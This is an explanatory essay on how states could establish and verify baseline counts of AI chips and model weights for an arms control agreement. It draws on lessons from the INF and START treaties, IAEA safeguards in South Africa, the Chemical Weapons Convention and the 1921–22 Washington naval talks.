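# Verified baselines for AI chips and model weights in arms control

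## What a verified baseline is and why an AI agreement would need one

In arms control, a baseline is the agreed count and description of what each party holds on a fixed date, and the parties measure all later limits against it. Suppose that two states, A and B, want to freeze their stocks of AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run large AI models. B accepts A's declaration of 1 million chips, but A disputes B's declaration of 200,000. A's intelligence services estimate that B has 300,000, partly because they believe that smugglers brought in chips that appear in no customs record. Both governments want the freeze, but they cannot agree on B's baseline. If they set it at 200,000 and A is right, B keeps 100,000 chips that the agreement doesn't cover. If they set it at 300,000 and B is right, B can buy another 100,000 chips without breaking the agreement.

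The two parties disagree about a fact, so better drafting would not resolve their dispute. They need a way of establishing that fact that both will accept.

### Declaring, checking and keeping a count

B's figure of 200,000 is a declaration, a party's formal statement of what it holds and where. A can doubt its correctness (whether the declared items are as B described them) or its completeness (whether B declared everything it holds). Suppose B lists twenty sites with 10,000 chips each. If inspectors visit all twenty, open the racks and find 10,000 chips of the stated type at each, they have good evidence that the declaration is correct, but they have learned almost nothing about whether a twenty-first site exists. Completeness is usually harder to establish because inspectors cannot visit a place they do not know about. They have to work from outside evidence, such as how many chips the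 factories made and who bought them.

An agreement involves three tasks. Each party must declare a count, which it can do only if it knows what its private companies own. Someone else must check that the count is correct and complete. Both sides must then keep the count valid as chips fail, owners resell them and operators move them between buildings. Arms control specialists call this third task continuity of knowledge, which means using unbroken records, seals or surveillance to show that a verified count still holds. The first two tasks produce a verified baseline, but without the third it may be out of date within months. Negotiators of nuclear and chemical weapons treaties faced all three tasks with missiles and poison gas.

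### What there is to count

Chips differ so much in speed that a raw count means little, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed, at 8-bit numerical precision, of an H100, a chip that the US company Nvidia introduced in 2022. That speed is about 2,000 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules, counts as roughly 0.15 of an H100-equivalent, so 100,000 of them count as 15,000. The H200 counts as exactly one because it has the same peak speed as the H100, although its larger memory lets it run many big models faster. Negotiators would have to agree on a unit before they could agree on a number, and any unit would favor some parties' stocks over others'.

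The parties would also have to decide which chips count toward each country's total. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the H200 is the most advanced Nvidia processor that Chinese buyers can obtain under US licences, and the US Commerce Department has added restrictions on Chinese access to advanced processors through data centres overseas. A Chinese company that rents computing power abroad uses chips located in another country and owned by another company. A baseline that counts chips by territory would leave these out of China's total, while one that counts by user would include them but require rental records.

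A cluster is a set of AI chips networked to work on one task. Developers train their largest models on clusters, and they state the size of a training run as a total of FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers stored in floating-point form. The total follows from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed of each × share of the peak achieved × time

A cluster of 10,000 H100s that runs for 90 days at 40 per cent of its peak 8-bit speed performs about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For scale, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector can also use the formula to calculate the largest run that a known cluster could have completed in a given period.

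Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that determine what the model does. Inspectors can count chips much as they count vehicles or missiles, because a chip sits in one place at a time, very few companies can manufacture the advanced ones, and many thousands together need a building with conspicuous power and cooling. Weights have none of these properties. They are an ordinary computer file that anyone with access can easily copy. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If B declares four models and shows all four, A cannot tell from those files whether a fifth exists, or how many copies of the four are stored elsewhere. When a developer has published a model for download, as many Chinese companies do, not even the developer knows how many copies exist.

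The parties can at least use a hash to record which file they were shown. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. If B gives A the file's hash today, A can confirm years later that a file is the same one, but the hash won't match a copy with even a trivial change.

### Which limits depend on the starting count

How much the dispute between A and B matters depends on the kind of limit they choose. The table continues the example and assumes that A was right, so B holds 300,000 H100-equivalents and has hidden 100,000 of them.

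| Limit | Role of the starting count | Effect of the hidden 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present stocks | It is the limit | B holds 300,000 under a limit of 200,000 |
| Ratio: A may hold four times B's stock | It sets the other side's ceiling | A must come down to 800,000, though the true figure would let it keep its full million |
| Cut of 50 per cent | It is the figure that B halves | B ends with 200,000, when a real halving would leave 150,000 |
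| No new training run above a set size | It shows where large clusters are | B could attempt a banned run on chips that nobody watches |
| Rule on chips made from now on | It separates old chips from new | None on compliance, though B goes on using them |

A freeze, a ratio and a percentage cut are all calculated from the baseline, so an error in the count becomes an error in the limit. The ratio multiplies the error, since each chip that B hides lowers A's limit by four. A party may also have reason to overstate its stock. If it expects a percentage cut, it can declare chips it does not have and later count them towards the reduction, and if it faces a freeze, it can inflate its figure to leave room for growth. Inspectors can catch inflation by asking to see the declared chips, which checks the declaration's correctness, but finding hidden chips means checking its completeness.

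A fixed ceiling, say 500,000 for each side, falls in between. Negotiators can set it without knowing how many each side has, but once it takes effect, inspectors need a full count to tell whether a party is under it.

A ban on new training runs above a certain size requires less. The verifier has to know about clusters large enough to break the ban, but can mostly ignore chips scattered through universities and small companies, at least while the largest runs need thousands of chips with fast connections between them. That assumption would weaken if developers learned to train well across distant sites. Large hidden clusters would still be a problem, because at the same efficiency as before, B's hidden 100,000 chips, networked together, would finish the run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in nine days.

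A rule on future production comes closest to working without a baseline, because the count starts from zero as new chips leave the factory. But if inspectors find a chip that is missing from the new records, its owner can claim it was made before the rule began. Inspectors would struggle to disprove this without some list or marking of the older chips.

### Where the politics stand

As of December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement that limits chips, clusters or models, but they have begun to discuss AI. After a summit in Beijing in May, Chinese officials said the two countries would pursue a dialogue on it. Little came of this over the summer, but a first session took place in September as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

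Later that month President Donald Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping met in Washington and made the arrangement more formal, with a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The two governments published slightly different texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council "in November 2026". Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

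It is uncertain whether the promised exchange took place. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for closer coordination on AI to prevent safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Reuters' *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). That conversation could count as the exchange, but the formal dialogue seems to have been scheduled separately. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that both sides confirmed a session for 27 November, though it is the only source for that date. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed the next dialogue for that month, but it is unconfirmed whether the delegations then met.

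Neither side publicly mentioned counts of chips or models as part of the agenda. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for Washington, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuantantian), an account with links to Chinese state media, listed three directions for the November talks in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: shared grades of AI risk, rules for reporting incidents, and a place for AI governance in wider exchanges that would let more countries be heard. Officials may have raised other things in private, but it would be surprising if they had begun comparing inventories of chips or models before defining an incident.

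Some of the groundwork for incident reports would also help establish a baseline. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US broadcaster VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring their major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would need similar reporting rules for chips, because a government that cannot make its companies report the chips they own cannot reliably declare how many there are.

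Few observers expect the talks to go that far soon. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration prefers the term "SI", for super intelligence, to "AI".) Trump and Xi were expected to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

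### Whether AI commitments can be verified at all

Baselines would be pointless if countries had no way to verify compliance with an AI agreement. David Sacks, a senior AI adviser to Trump, argued on Fox News in September that AI differs from the nuclear rivalry with the Soviet Union because the United States could not check whether China was honouring any commitment. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as reported in Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He added that China had already rejected slowing down the most advanced development.

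For some commitments he has a strong case, and the clearest example comes from his own administration. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA did not find this understanding in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. It is hard to see how they could, because a foreign inspector would have no trace to examine that showed whether an officer had weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. A promise to hold no secret copies of a model would be similarly hard to verify.

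Researchers working on verification have mostly considered other commitments, which involve large amounts of hardware. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* sets out a scheme for verifying rules on large training runs. Chips would save occasional snapshots of the weights during training, developers would keep records of how they produced them, and inspectors would compare the two. In the 2025 paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale development and deployment through six largely independent approaches. Some use security features built into the chips, some use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Baker and colleagues also warned that many of the technologies had yet to be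 built or stress-tested.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Sacks was speaking of any commitment in the present, while the researchers claim that a particular class of commitments could become checkable after a good deal of engineering. Their own account of the unfinished work mostly supports Sacks if the question is whether Washington could verify a Chinese promise on training runs next month. But to show that verification is impossible in principle, he would have to explain why chips, which are scarce, bulky in quantity and made by few companies, should be harder to monitor than the weapons that earlier treaties covered.

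Better monitoring devices would not by themselves reveal undeclared chips. Shavit's snapshots come from chips that inspectors know about, and a monitoring device reports only on the chip it is attached to. If B had such devices on all 200,000 of its declared chips, A would learn a great deal about how B used them but still not know whether the other 100,000 existed. Shavit therefore included monitoring of the chip supply chain, so that no state could quietly build up a large stock outside the scheme. For chips already sold, that means reconstructing years of production and purchases that took place before anyone agreed to keep count.

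## How earlier treaties fixed and checked a starting count

Negotiators have established starting counts in two main ways. In treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, each country listed its own weapons and then sent inspectors to check the other's list. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state sends its first report to an international body, whose staff check it on behalf of all the members. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a good example of the first method because its official record is unusually full and the two governments had a checked count less than nine months after signing.

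### The INF data exchange

Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, along with the launchers and support equipment. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987, and their governments attached a memorandum of what each side held on 1 November. These totals come from the corrected text in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987):

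| Holdings on 1 November 1987 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range missiles, deployed | 429 | 470 |
| Intermediate-range missiles, non-deployed | 260 | 356 |
| Shorter-range missiles, deployed | 0 | 387 |
| Shorter-range missiles, non-deployed | 170 | 539 |
| All missiles | 859 | 1,752 |
| All launchers | 283 | 845 |

About half of each side's missiles were non-deployed, meaning they were away from their operating areas or bases, for instance in a storage or repair depot. Counting only the missiles at operating bases would have missed them.

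Both governments also broke the totals down by site. For the base at Postavy, the Soviet entry in the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of the Data Base* (Federation of American Scientists) gives the latitude and longitude to the second and lists nine SS-20 missiles (a mobile type with three warheads), along with nine each of launchers, launch canisters and fixed launcher shelters. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that one visit can expose a false figure for a facility, whereas an inspector would have to know about many facilities to show that a national total was false.

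The negotiators had to decide what counted as one missile. Crews stored or moved some ballistic missiles in separate stages, so the longest stage counted as a complete missile. A launch canister of the relevant type counted as a missile unless its owner could prove to the other side that it held no missile. For a cruise missile, the airframe counted. These rules stopped a party from lowering its declared count by taking missiles apart.

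The first figures contained mistakes. An uncorrected copy of the memorandum lists 178 American shorter-range missiles instead of 170, and in May 1988 the two governments exchanged notes to correct errors in the site diagrams. They had planned to produce new figures anyway, as of the day the treaty took effect, 1 June 1988. On that day, the United States declared 846 missiles at 31 sites and the Soviet Union declared 1,846 at 130 sites, according to the US inspection agency's official history.

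The new Soviet total was 94 higher than the November total. The treaty had separate provisions for missiles that a side had tested but never deployed, such as the Soviet SSC-X-4, and the November totals may leave them out, which could explain some of the difference. Two honest counts of the same stock can differ by dozens of items if they use different categories.

### Sixty days of baseline inspections

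Inspectors could start checking the new figures 30 days after the treaty took effect and had to finish by day 90. In *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities*, an officer of the US inspection agency told the Los Angeles Times that a baseline inspection was "basically to count and record".

The first American inspection followed a fixed sequence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *First American Inspections*, Washington sent the Soviet government the team members' names and arrival time sixteen hours before they were due in Moscow. After landing on 1 July, the team leader had to wait at least four hours before naming the site he wanted to inspect. He chose Rechitsa, an SS-20 base in what is now Belarus, and the Soviet escorts then had nine hours to get the team there. That left the Soviets little time to bring in missiles to match a false count or to remove surplus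 ones.

At the base, the Soviet commander gave the inspectors a site diagram and the exact number of treaty items present. The inspectors could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold a treaty item. They had up to 24 hours but took about eight. According to the agency's account on the Federation of American Scientists site, the two team leaders then signed a report that recorded only facts, such as the numbers of missiles, stages and launchers, and each side kept a copy.

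American teams inspected all 130 Soviet sites that summer, through 114 baseline inspections and 16 closeout inspections. The closeout inspections confirmed that treaty activity had ended at sites that no longer held missiles, and they counted as baseline inspections during this period. The work took twenty teams of up to ten people each, and the Air Force flew 54 missions from Frankfurt to Moscow and 31 from Japan to Ulan-Ude in eastern Siberia. At times, fewer than 15 of the inspection agency's 120 staff were left in Washington, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Critical Logistical Infrastructure*.

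All these visits were to sites the Soviet Union had declared. General Roland Lajoie, who headed the agency, later stressed that INF inspection was "not an anytime/anywhere regime". To find undeclared missiles, each side relied on national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors), and both had agreed not to interfere with the other's sensors or hide treaty items from them. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* notes that the inspections did not cover missiles belonging to allied states, such as West Germany's Pershing IAs.

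Because the treaty banned these missiles completely, a gap in the baseline mattered less than it would have in a partial cut. After the deadline for destruction, even one remaining missile was a violation, so neither side needed an exact total to recognise one. Baker adds that a party would have had to flight-test banned missiles to maintain or improve them, and the other side could detect such tests from a distance. An agreement that let each party keep some of its AI chips would have neither advantage.

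### Keeping the INF count up to date

After the baseline inspections, each government sent the other a full update every six months. Between updates, it had to report the destruction of any missile or launcher within 48 hours. A move between sites could take no more than 25 days. Within 48 hours of the move ending, the owner had to report the route, the dates and the item's location at least once every four days along the way. Inspectors could return to declared sites at short notice up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five, and 10 times a year for the last five.

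Each side also watched the gates of one factory in the other's country. American monitors lived near the Votkinsk plant, where Soviet workers assembled a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked like part of the banned SS-20. Soviet monitors watched a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah. This let each side check what left the plant without seeing how anything inside was made.

By May 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles, exactly the total they had declared in June 1988. The match shows that the records were consistent throughout, but the totals would still have matched if either country had kept a missile out of the records.

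### What START I and New START added

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I in 1991, and the United States and Russia signed New START in 2010. Both treaties limited long-range nuclear weapons without banning them. Each side would keep large stocks for years, so inspectors had to tell permitted missiles from surplus ones.

START I required unique identifiers, in practice serial numbers, for mobile long-range missiles, and New START extended them to all long-range missiles and heavy bombers. If an inspector at a base found a missile listed at a repair depot in the owner's latest data, the owner had to explain the discrepancy. With only a count, a party could have moved the same missile between two bases and shown it at both.

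The parties also agreed on how to recognise each type. START I required different types of missile to have distinguishing features that an inspector could see or measure. At exhibitions, the owner displayed an example of a type so that the other side's inspectors could examine it, record its dimensions and recognise the type later. A party that introduced a new type had to exhibit it too.

Warheads were harder to count because they sit under the missile's nose cone, and a single missile can carry several. Under START I, every missile of a type counted as carrying the number of warheads listed for that type, according to the treaty text published by Equipo Nizkor, so the basic count didn't require opening missiles. Similarly, a canister that had left the plant where it was loaded counted as holding a missile until the missile was launched or removed for destruction. The drawback of the warhead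 rule was that a missile with fewer warheads than its listed number still counted in full. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads actually on a missile they had selected, and the host could cover the warheads to hide their design.

New START also required extensive record-keeping. Each party had to supply its first data within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, update them every six months, and report most changes within five days. The treaty limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, yet by the US government's count the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications between 2011 and early 2023.

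### Reporting to an international body

The Non-Proliferation Treaty applies to far more countries, and having each one inspect all the others would be unworkable. States that join without nuclear weapons must instead accept safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Each state must send the IAEA an initial report of all the nuclear material that safeguards cover within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. Inspectors then visit the declared facilities to check the report.

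This baseline is a set of accounts that record how many kilograms of each type of uranium or plutonium are at each place. The state must require plant operators, including private companies, to keep these accounts. Inspectors count containers, weigh them, measure their radiation and send samples to laboratories. According to Baker, inspectors make quick measurements of many containers to detect a large theft from a few, and precise measurements of a random sample to detect small thefts from many. For the most sensitive material, the IAEA aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion. Where material stays in storage, seals and cameras can preserve a verified count between visits.

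For decades the safeguards system mainly checked whether declared material was where it should be. Governments widened it after Iraq came close to building a bomb in the early 1990s, using undeclared plants. If a state adds an Additional Protocol to its safeguards agreement, inspectors can ask to go almost anywhere in the country, though they usually do so only after an intelligence service has told them where to look.

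The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a similar first step. Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, how much of each chemical it holds and the exact location of every store, with a detailed inventory for each. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit promptly to check the declaration, and they can use seals and markers to keep the inventory fixed until the state destroys the weapons. Governments must also collect and submit declarations from chemical companies whose plants make or use listed chemicals above set amounts.

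Two of the Convention's provisions address omissions from a first declaration. Any member can request a short-notice challenge inspection of a place that another member has not declared. The Convention also lets states leave out weapons buried on their own territory before 1977, so long as they stay buried, and weapons dumped at sea before 1985. Few governments could have produced a reliable inventory of either, and requiring one would have made every declaration open to dispute.

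### South Africa and the test of completeness

South Africa's safeguards agreement took effect on 16 September 1991, and its first report, dated 30 October, gave its nuclear inventory as of 30 September. It had produced highly enriched uranium, the kind used in bombs, for more than a decade at a plant that no international inspector had checked, so IAEA member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete. Demetrius Perricos, an IAEA inspector, later described the change in thinking after Iraq and North Korea as "Correctness is not good enough, completeness is where we need to go," in an interview published by PNNL, a US national laboratory.

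South Africa had not told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had built six nuclear bombs and part of a seventh. It had taken them apart, melted down the uranium and returned it to the civilian Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991, ten days before its safeguards agreement took effect. Its first report to the agency listed the uranium as ordinary stock. Inspectors could weigh the metal to confirm the reported amount, but they needed another way to tell whether it was all that South Africa had ever made.

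They tried to reconstruct fifteen years of production. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant divides it into a small amount of product with more uranium-235 and a large amount of depleted uranium with less. None of the uranium-235 disappears, so:

uranium-235 in feed = uranium-235 in product + uranium-235 in depleted uranium + losses

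If inspectors know how much uranium-235 went into an enrichment plant and how much remains in the depleted uranium, they can calculate how much enriched uranium the plant made. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the sums for the country's two enrichment plants did not quite balance. The plant that made the bomb material had measured its enriched uranium properly but had no formal system for measuring depleted uranium, which its managers considered almost worthless. If a plant with 300 tonnes of depleted uranium overstates the uranium-235 content by 0.01 percentage points, the error is 30 kilograms of uranium-235, more than the 25 kilograms in highly enriched form that the IAEA treats as roughly enough for a bomb.

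The team therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on those measurements. South Africa first offered the bomb-material plant's operating records, which the team considered insufficient. The team then obtained accounting records for both plants, data on imports, and the first plant's electricity consumption since 1980. A plant that had secretly made more product would have needed more electricity, more running time or more feed. The team compared these records with each other and with the declared output, analysed many uranium samples, and found no contradiction. It was lucky that many of the records survived from the mid-1970s, since safeguards agreements require operators to keep records for only five years. South Africa withheld the shipping documents for some imports to protect its suppliers.

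In September 1992 the team reported no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. It had visited Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert, after receiving information about the site, and reported finding an air force storage building there but no sign of nuclear testing. South Africa had drilled two shafts at Vastrap for nuclear tests in the 1970s, although it never carried out a test.

President F. W. de Klerk revealed South Africa's weapons programme on 24 March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying its technical documents. The IAEA extended its investigation to the bombs. Inspectors reviewed thousands more operating records, and technical reports on how uranium had been lost to chemical reactions inside the plant. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes 22 missions since November 1991, with more than 150 site inspections. The team had substantially reduced the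 discrepancy at the bomb-material plant, and judged it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what the plant could have produced.

That wording left some uncertainty, and the IAEA did not quantify the discrepancy in either report. Nobody had kept records of the natural and depleted uranium used in the weapons programme or of how technicians dismantled the first device, and the imbalance at the second enrichment plant was still unresolved. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that 2010 was the first year for which the agency drew its "broad conclusion" that it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities in South Africa. That was 19 years after the first report. The accounts did not cause all of the delay, because the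 IAEA draws this conclusion only for states with an Additional Protocol, and South Africa did not adopt one until 2002.

South Africa had strong reasons to cooperate by then. It had given up its weapons, let inspectors into every site they asked to see, and kept unusually old records. A government that wanted to hide part of its stock would have given inspectors much less access and far fewer records.

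### Nuclear archaeology

Paper records can be lost or forged, but a reactor's materials contain evidence of how much it has produced. In 1993, the American physicist Steve Fetter proposed using this evidence to check declarations, an approach that became known as nuclear archaeology.

A reactor makes plutonium when uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons. Some of the neutrons also hit the structure around the fuel, which in many military reactors is made of graphite blocks. Graphite contains traces of boron, which has two stable isotopes. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons readily and turns into other elements, while boron-11 hardly changes, so the ratio of one to the other falls as the reactor runs. If R₀ is the original ratio and R the ratio in a sample today, then approximately:

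R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ), and therefore Φ = ln(R₀ / R) ÷ σ

Here Φ is the total number of neutrons that passed through each unit of area at that point, and σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs them. In a reactor that has run for a long time, almost no boron-10 is left, so analysts use elements such as titanium, whose isotopes change more slowly. They take samples at many points and use a computer model of the reactor to estimate its lifetime plutonium output, which they can compare with the declaration.

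This method requires access to the reactor core and a good knowledge of its design. If a country had made 100 tonnes of plutonium and the estimate were good to within 3 per cent, the uncertainty would be 3 tonnes, enough for about 375 bombs at the 8 kilograms that the IAEA assumes for each. The method estimates only how much plutonium the reactor made, so inspectors still have to find out where it went.

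No comparable method appears to exist for chip factories, and a used chip doesn't carry a reliable physical record of all the calculations it has done. Anyone reconstructing past chip production would have to work as the inspectors in South Africa mostly did, comparing records of materials, electricity, output and deliveries that different people kept for different reasons.

### How much carries over to AI chips

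Baker's 2023 study examines whether states could verify an AI agreement with methods they have already accepted for nuclear weapons. The agreement would set rules for training models on thousands of specialised chips, and compliance would be verified partly through mechanisms built into the chips. The three main obstacles are that companies and governments would fear for their secrets, inspections would cost money and disrupt work, and there would be no legal precedent. Baker concludes that each could become manageable with enough preparation, meaning that some nuclear verification system succeeded despite a similar or greater difficulty.

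History gives this argument some support. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which is evidence against the idea that no government would disclose the location of its data centres. Baker also finds no known major failure in the strongest nuclear inspection systems, although weaker predecessors repeatedly missed secret plants. But the study's conclusion depends on inspection methods that protect secrets and on chip mechanisms, both of which needed further development in 2023. A baseline would also have to include chips that companies bought before such mechanisms existed.

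*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises another objection. It argues that nuclear verification relied on physical measurements that trained experts could check independently, and that no equivalent exists for detecting harmful behaviour by an AI system in advance. This is a serious problem for rules about what models may do, but less so for a count of chips, which inspectors can see, weigh and test.

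Several parts of the INF and START systems would transfer to chips with little change. Parties could declare their stocks by site and by type, fix a date for the count, and update it on a schedule. They would need rules for what counts as one chip, since companies sell processors singly, on boards and in complete servers. Without such rules, companies could take servers apart to lower the total. Parties could count every chip of a model at its listed peak speed, as START I counted every missile as carrying its listed number of warheads, so that no owner could claim a lower figure for chips it was running slowly. Manufacturers could supply examples of each model for inspectors to examine.

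The two INF declarations of June 1988 covered 7,771 items of all kinds, fewer than the 10,000 chips at just one of the twenty sites that country B declared in the earlier example. But inspectors can test whether B's list is correct without checking every chip. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 200,000 entries are false, and that inspectors can pick chips at random from the list and find each one. The chance that n random checks all miss the false entries is about 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 10 per cent at 230 checks. The number of checks needed would be almost the same for 2 million chips. However large the sample, though, it can't reveal the 100,000 chips that B left off the list.

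Fast replacement is harder to handle. The INF parties had stopped making the missiles they were counting, so after June 1988 the total could only fall. Chip factories will presumably keep running, and data centres constantly replace failed or outdated hardware. If B replaced 5 per cent of its declared chips each year, it would make 10,000 changes annually, whereas New START generated about 25,000 notifications in twelve years. Operators could report monthly from their own inventory software, but inspectors would then depend on company records much more than American officers did when they counted missiles at Rechitsa.

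Those companies are private, while the INF missiles belonged to the two governments that declared them. Nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention are closer precedents because both require governments to collect figures from commercial operators. Neither establishes which country's total should include chips rented abroad. The INF negotiators avoided a similar problem by leaving out their allies' missiles.

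Chips also leave behind no equivalent of the radioactive particles that have helped nuclear inspectors find hidden sites. By wiping a cloth over a surface, inspectors can pick up traces of uranium or plutonium that the state has not explained. If B emptied an undeclared data centre before inspectors arrived, they might find heavy power cables and cooling equipment, but no evidence of how many chips had been there.

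Baker advises starting with a limited system that states can expand later, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles before accepting them for long-range ones, and the IAEA checked individual reactors before it covered whole countries. For chips, states could start by requiring manufacturers, sellers and data-centre operators to keep their records, so that inspectors who arrive years later don't have to rely on the luck that helped them in South Africa.

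## How disputed or unmarked stocks have held up agreements

Disputes over a starting count have delayed agreements by anywhere from two weeks to more than a decade, and inspectors never settled North Korea's count. In some disputes, each side knew roughly what the other had but they disagreed about how to count it, while in others nobody outside the country knew what it had.

### The battleship Mutsu

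At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, the United States, Britain and Japan tried to end a race to build battleships. Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that they build no battleships or battlecruisers for ten years, scrap all those under construction and some older ones, and fix their navies at a ratio of 5:5:3. According to an article in U.S. Naval Institute Proceedings, American planners had rejected budgets as a measure of strength because governments could disguise them too easily, and numbers of sailors because wages and reserves varied between countries. They chose displacement, a ship's weight in tons, as the hardest measure to manipulate, but they still had to decide which ships to count.

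The American plan, which Harding and Hughes (1921) presented in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, counted work already done on unfinished ships towards a navy's existing strength. A half-finished ship counted as half a ship, according to *The Naval Ratio* (1921) in New Zealand's Hokitika Guardian. This favoured the United States, which had fifteen ships under construction. If one navy has ten finished ships and six half-finished ones, a navy with seven finished ships has 70 per cent of its strength when only finished ships count, but 54 per cent when the half-finished ones count too. Japan wanted a ratio of 70 per cent, and the newspaper carried a claim that Japan's real strength was nearer 50 per cent than 60.

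Hughes also put Japan's newest battleship, the Mutsu, on the list for scrapping because he classed her as unfinished. Japan replied that she was complete and had entered service on 24 October, nineteen days before the conference opened. A navy can commission a ship while workers are still fitting her out, so the date alone doesn't prove she was finished, and the history site Navy General Board describes her as still under construction at the time. Because every unfinished ship had to be scrapped, the last few weeks of work decided whether Japan kept the Mutsu, even though the difference between 98 and 100 per cent complete would hardly have affected a measure of Japan's strength.

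The talks were deadlocked by 30 November. Japan then accepted the ratio, but its chief delegate, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, pleaded to keep the Mutsu because public feeling at home was so strong, according to *The Naval Ratio*, a New Zealand Herald report from that December. Hughes told him that if Japan kept the ship, the United States and Britain would have to build as well. The three chief delegates worked out a trade between 12 and 14 December. Japan kept the Mutsu and scrapped an older ship, and the United States finished two ships that Hughes had offered to scrap. Britain could build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each in return for scrapping four older ones. The treaty's long-term ceilings were 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan, 5 per cent above Hughes's original figures.

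Everyone at the conference knew that the Mutsu existed and roughly what she could do, which is probably why they settled the matter so quickly. Countries could also bargain with ships that hardly existed. Britain had ordered four huge battlecruisers only weeks before the conference. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that Britain formalised the orders purely as bargaining counters and that the Treasury never intended to fund them, yet the ships were included in the tonnage that Britain gave up. *Disarmament*, a news cable of December 1921, reported that France asked for credit for ships it would have built if the war had not intervened.

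Construction continued during the talks. The Hokitika Guardian reported the launch of the battleship West Virginia on 19 November, a week after Hughes had offered to scrap it. The ship escaped scrapping because the American delegation chose to keep the ships on which the United States had spent the most. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington (BB-47), construction canceled 1922*, its sister ship, the Washington, was nearly 76 per cent complete when work stopped in February 1922, and the navy sank it as a gunnery target two years later.

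### Fifteen years of rival troop counts

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks opened in Vienna in October 1973. NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact wanted to reduce their forces in an area covering West Germany, the Low Countries, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The West estimated that the Pact had 925,000 ground troops there against NATO's 777,000. The East gave no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000. Western estimates for the same date were more than 150,000 higher, according to *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981).

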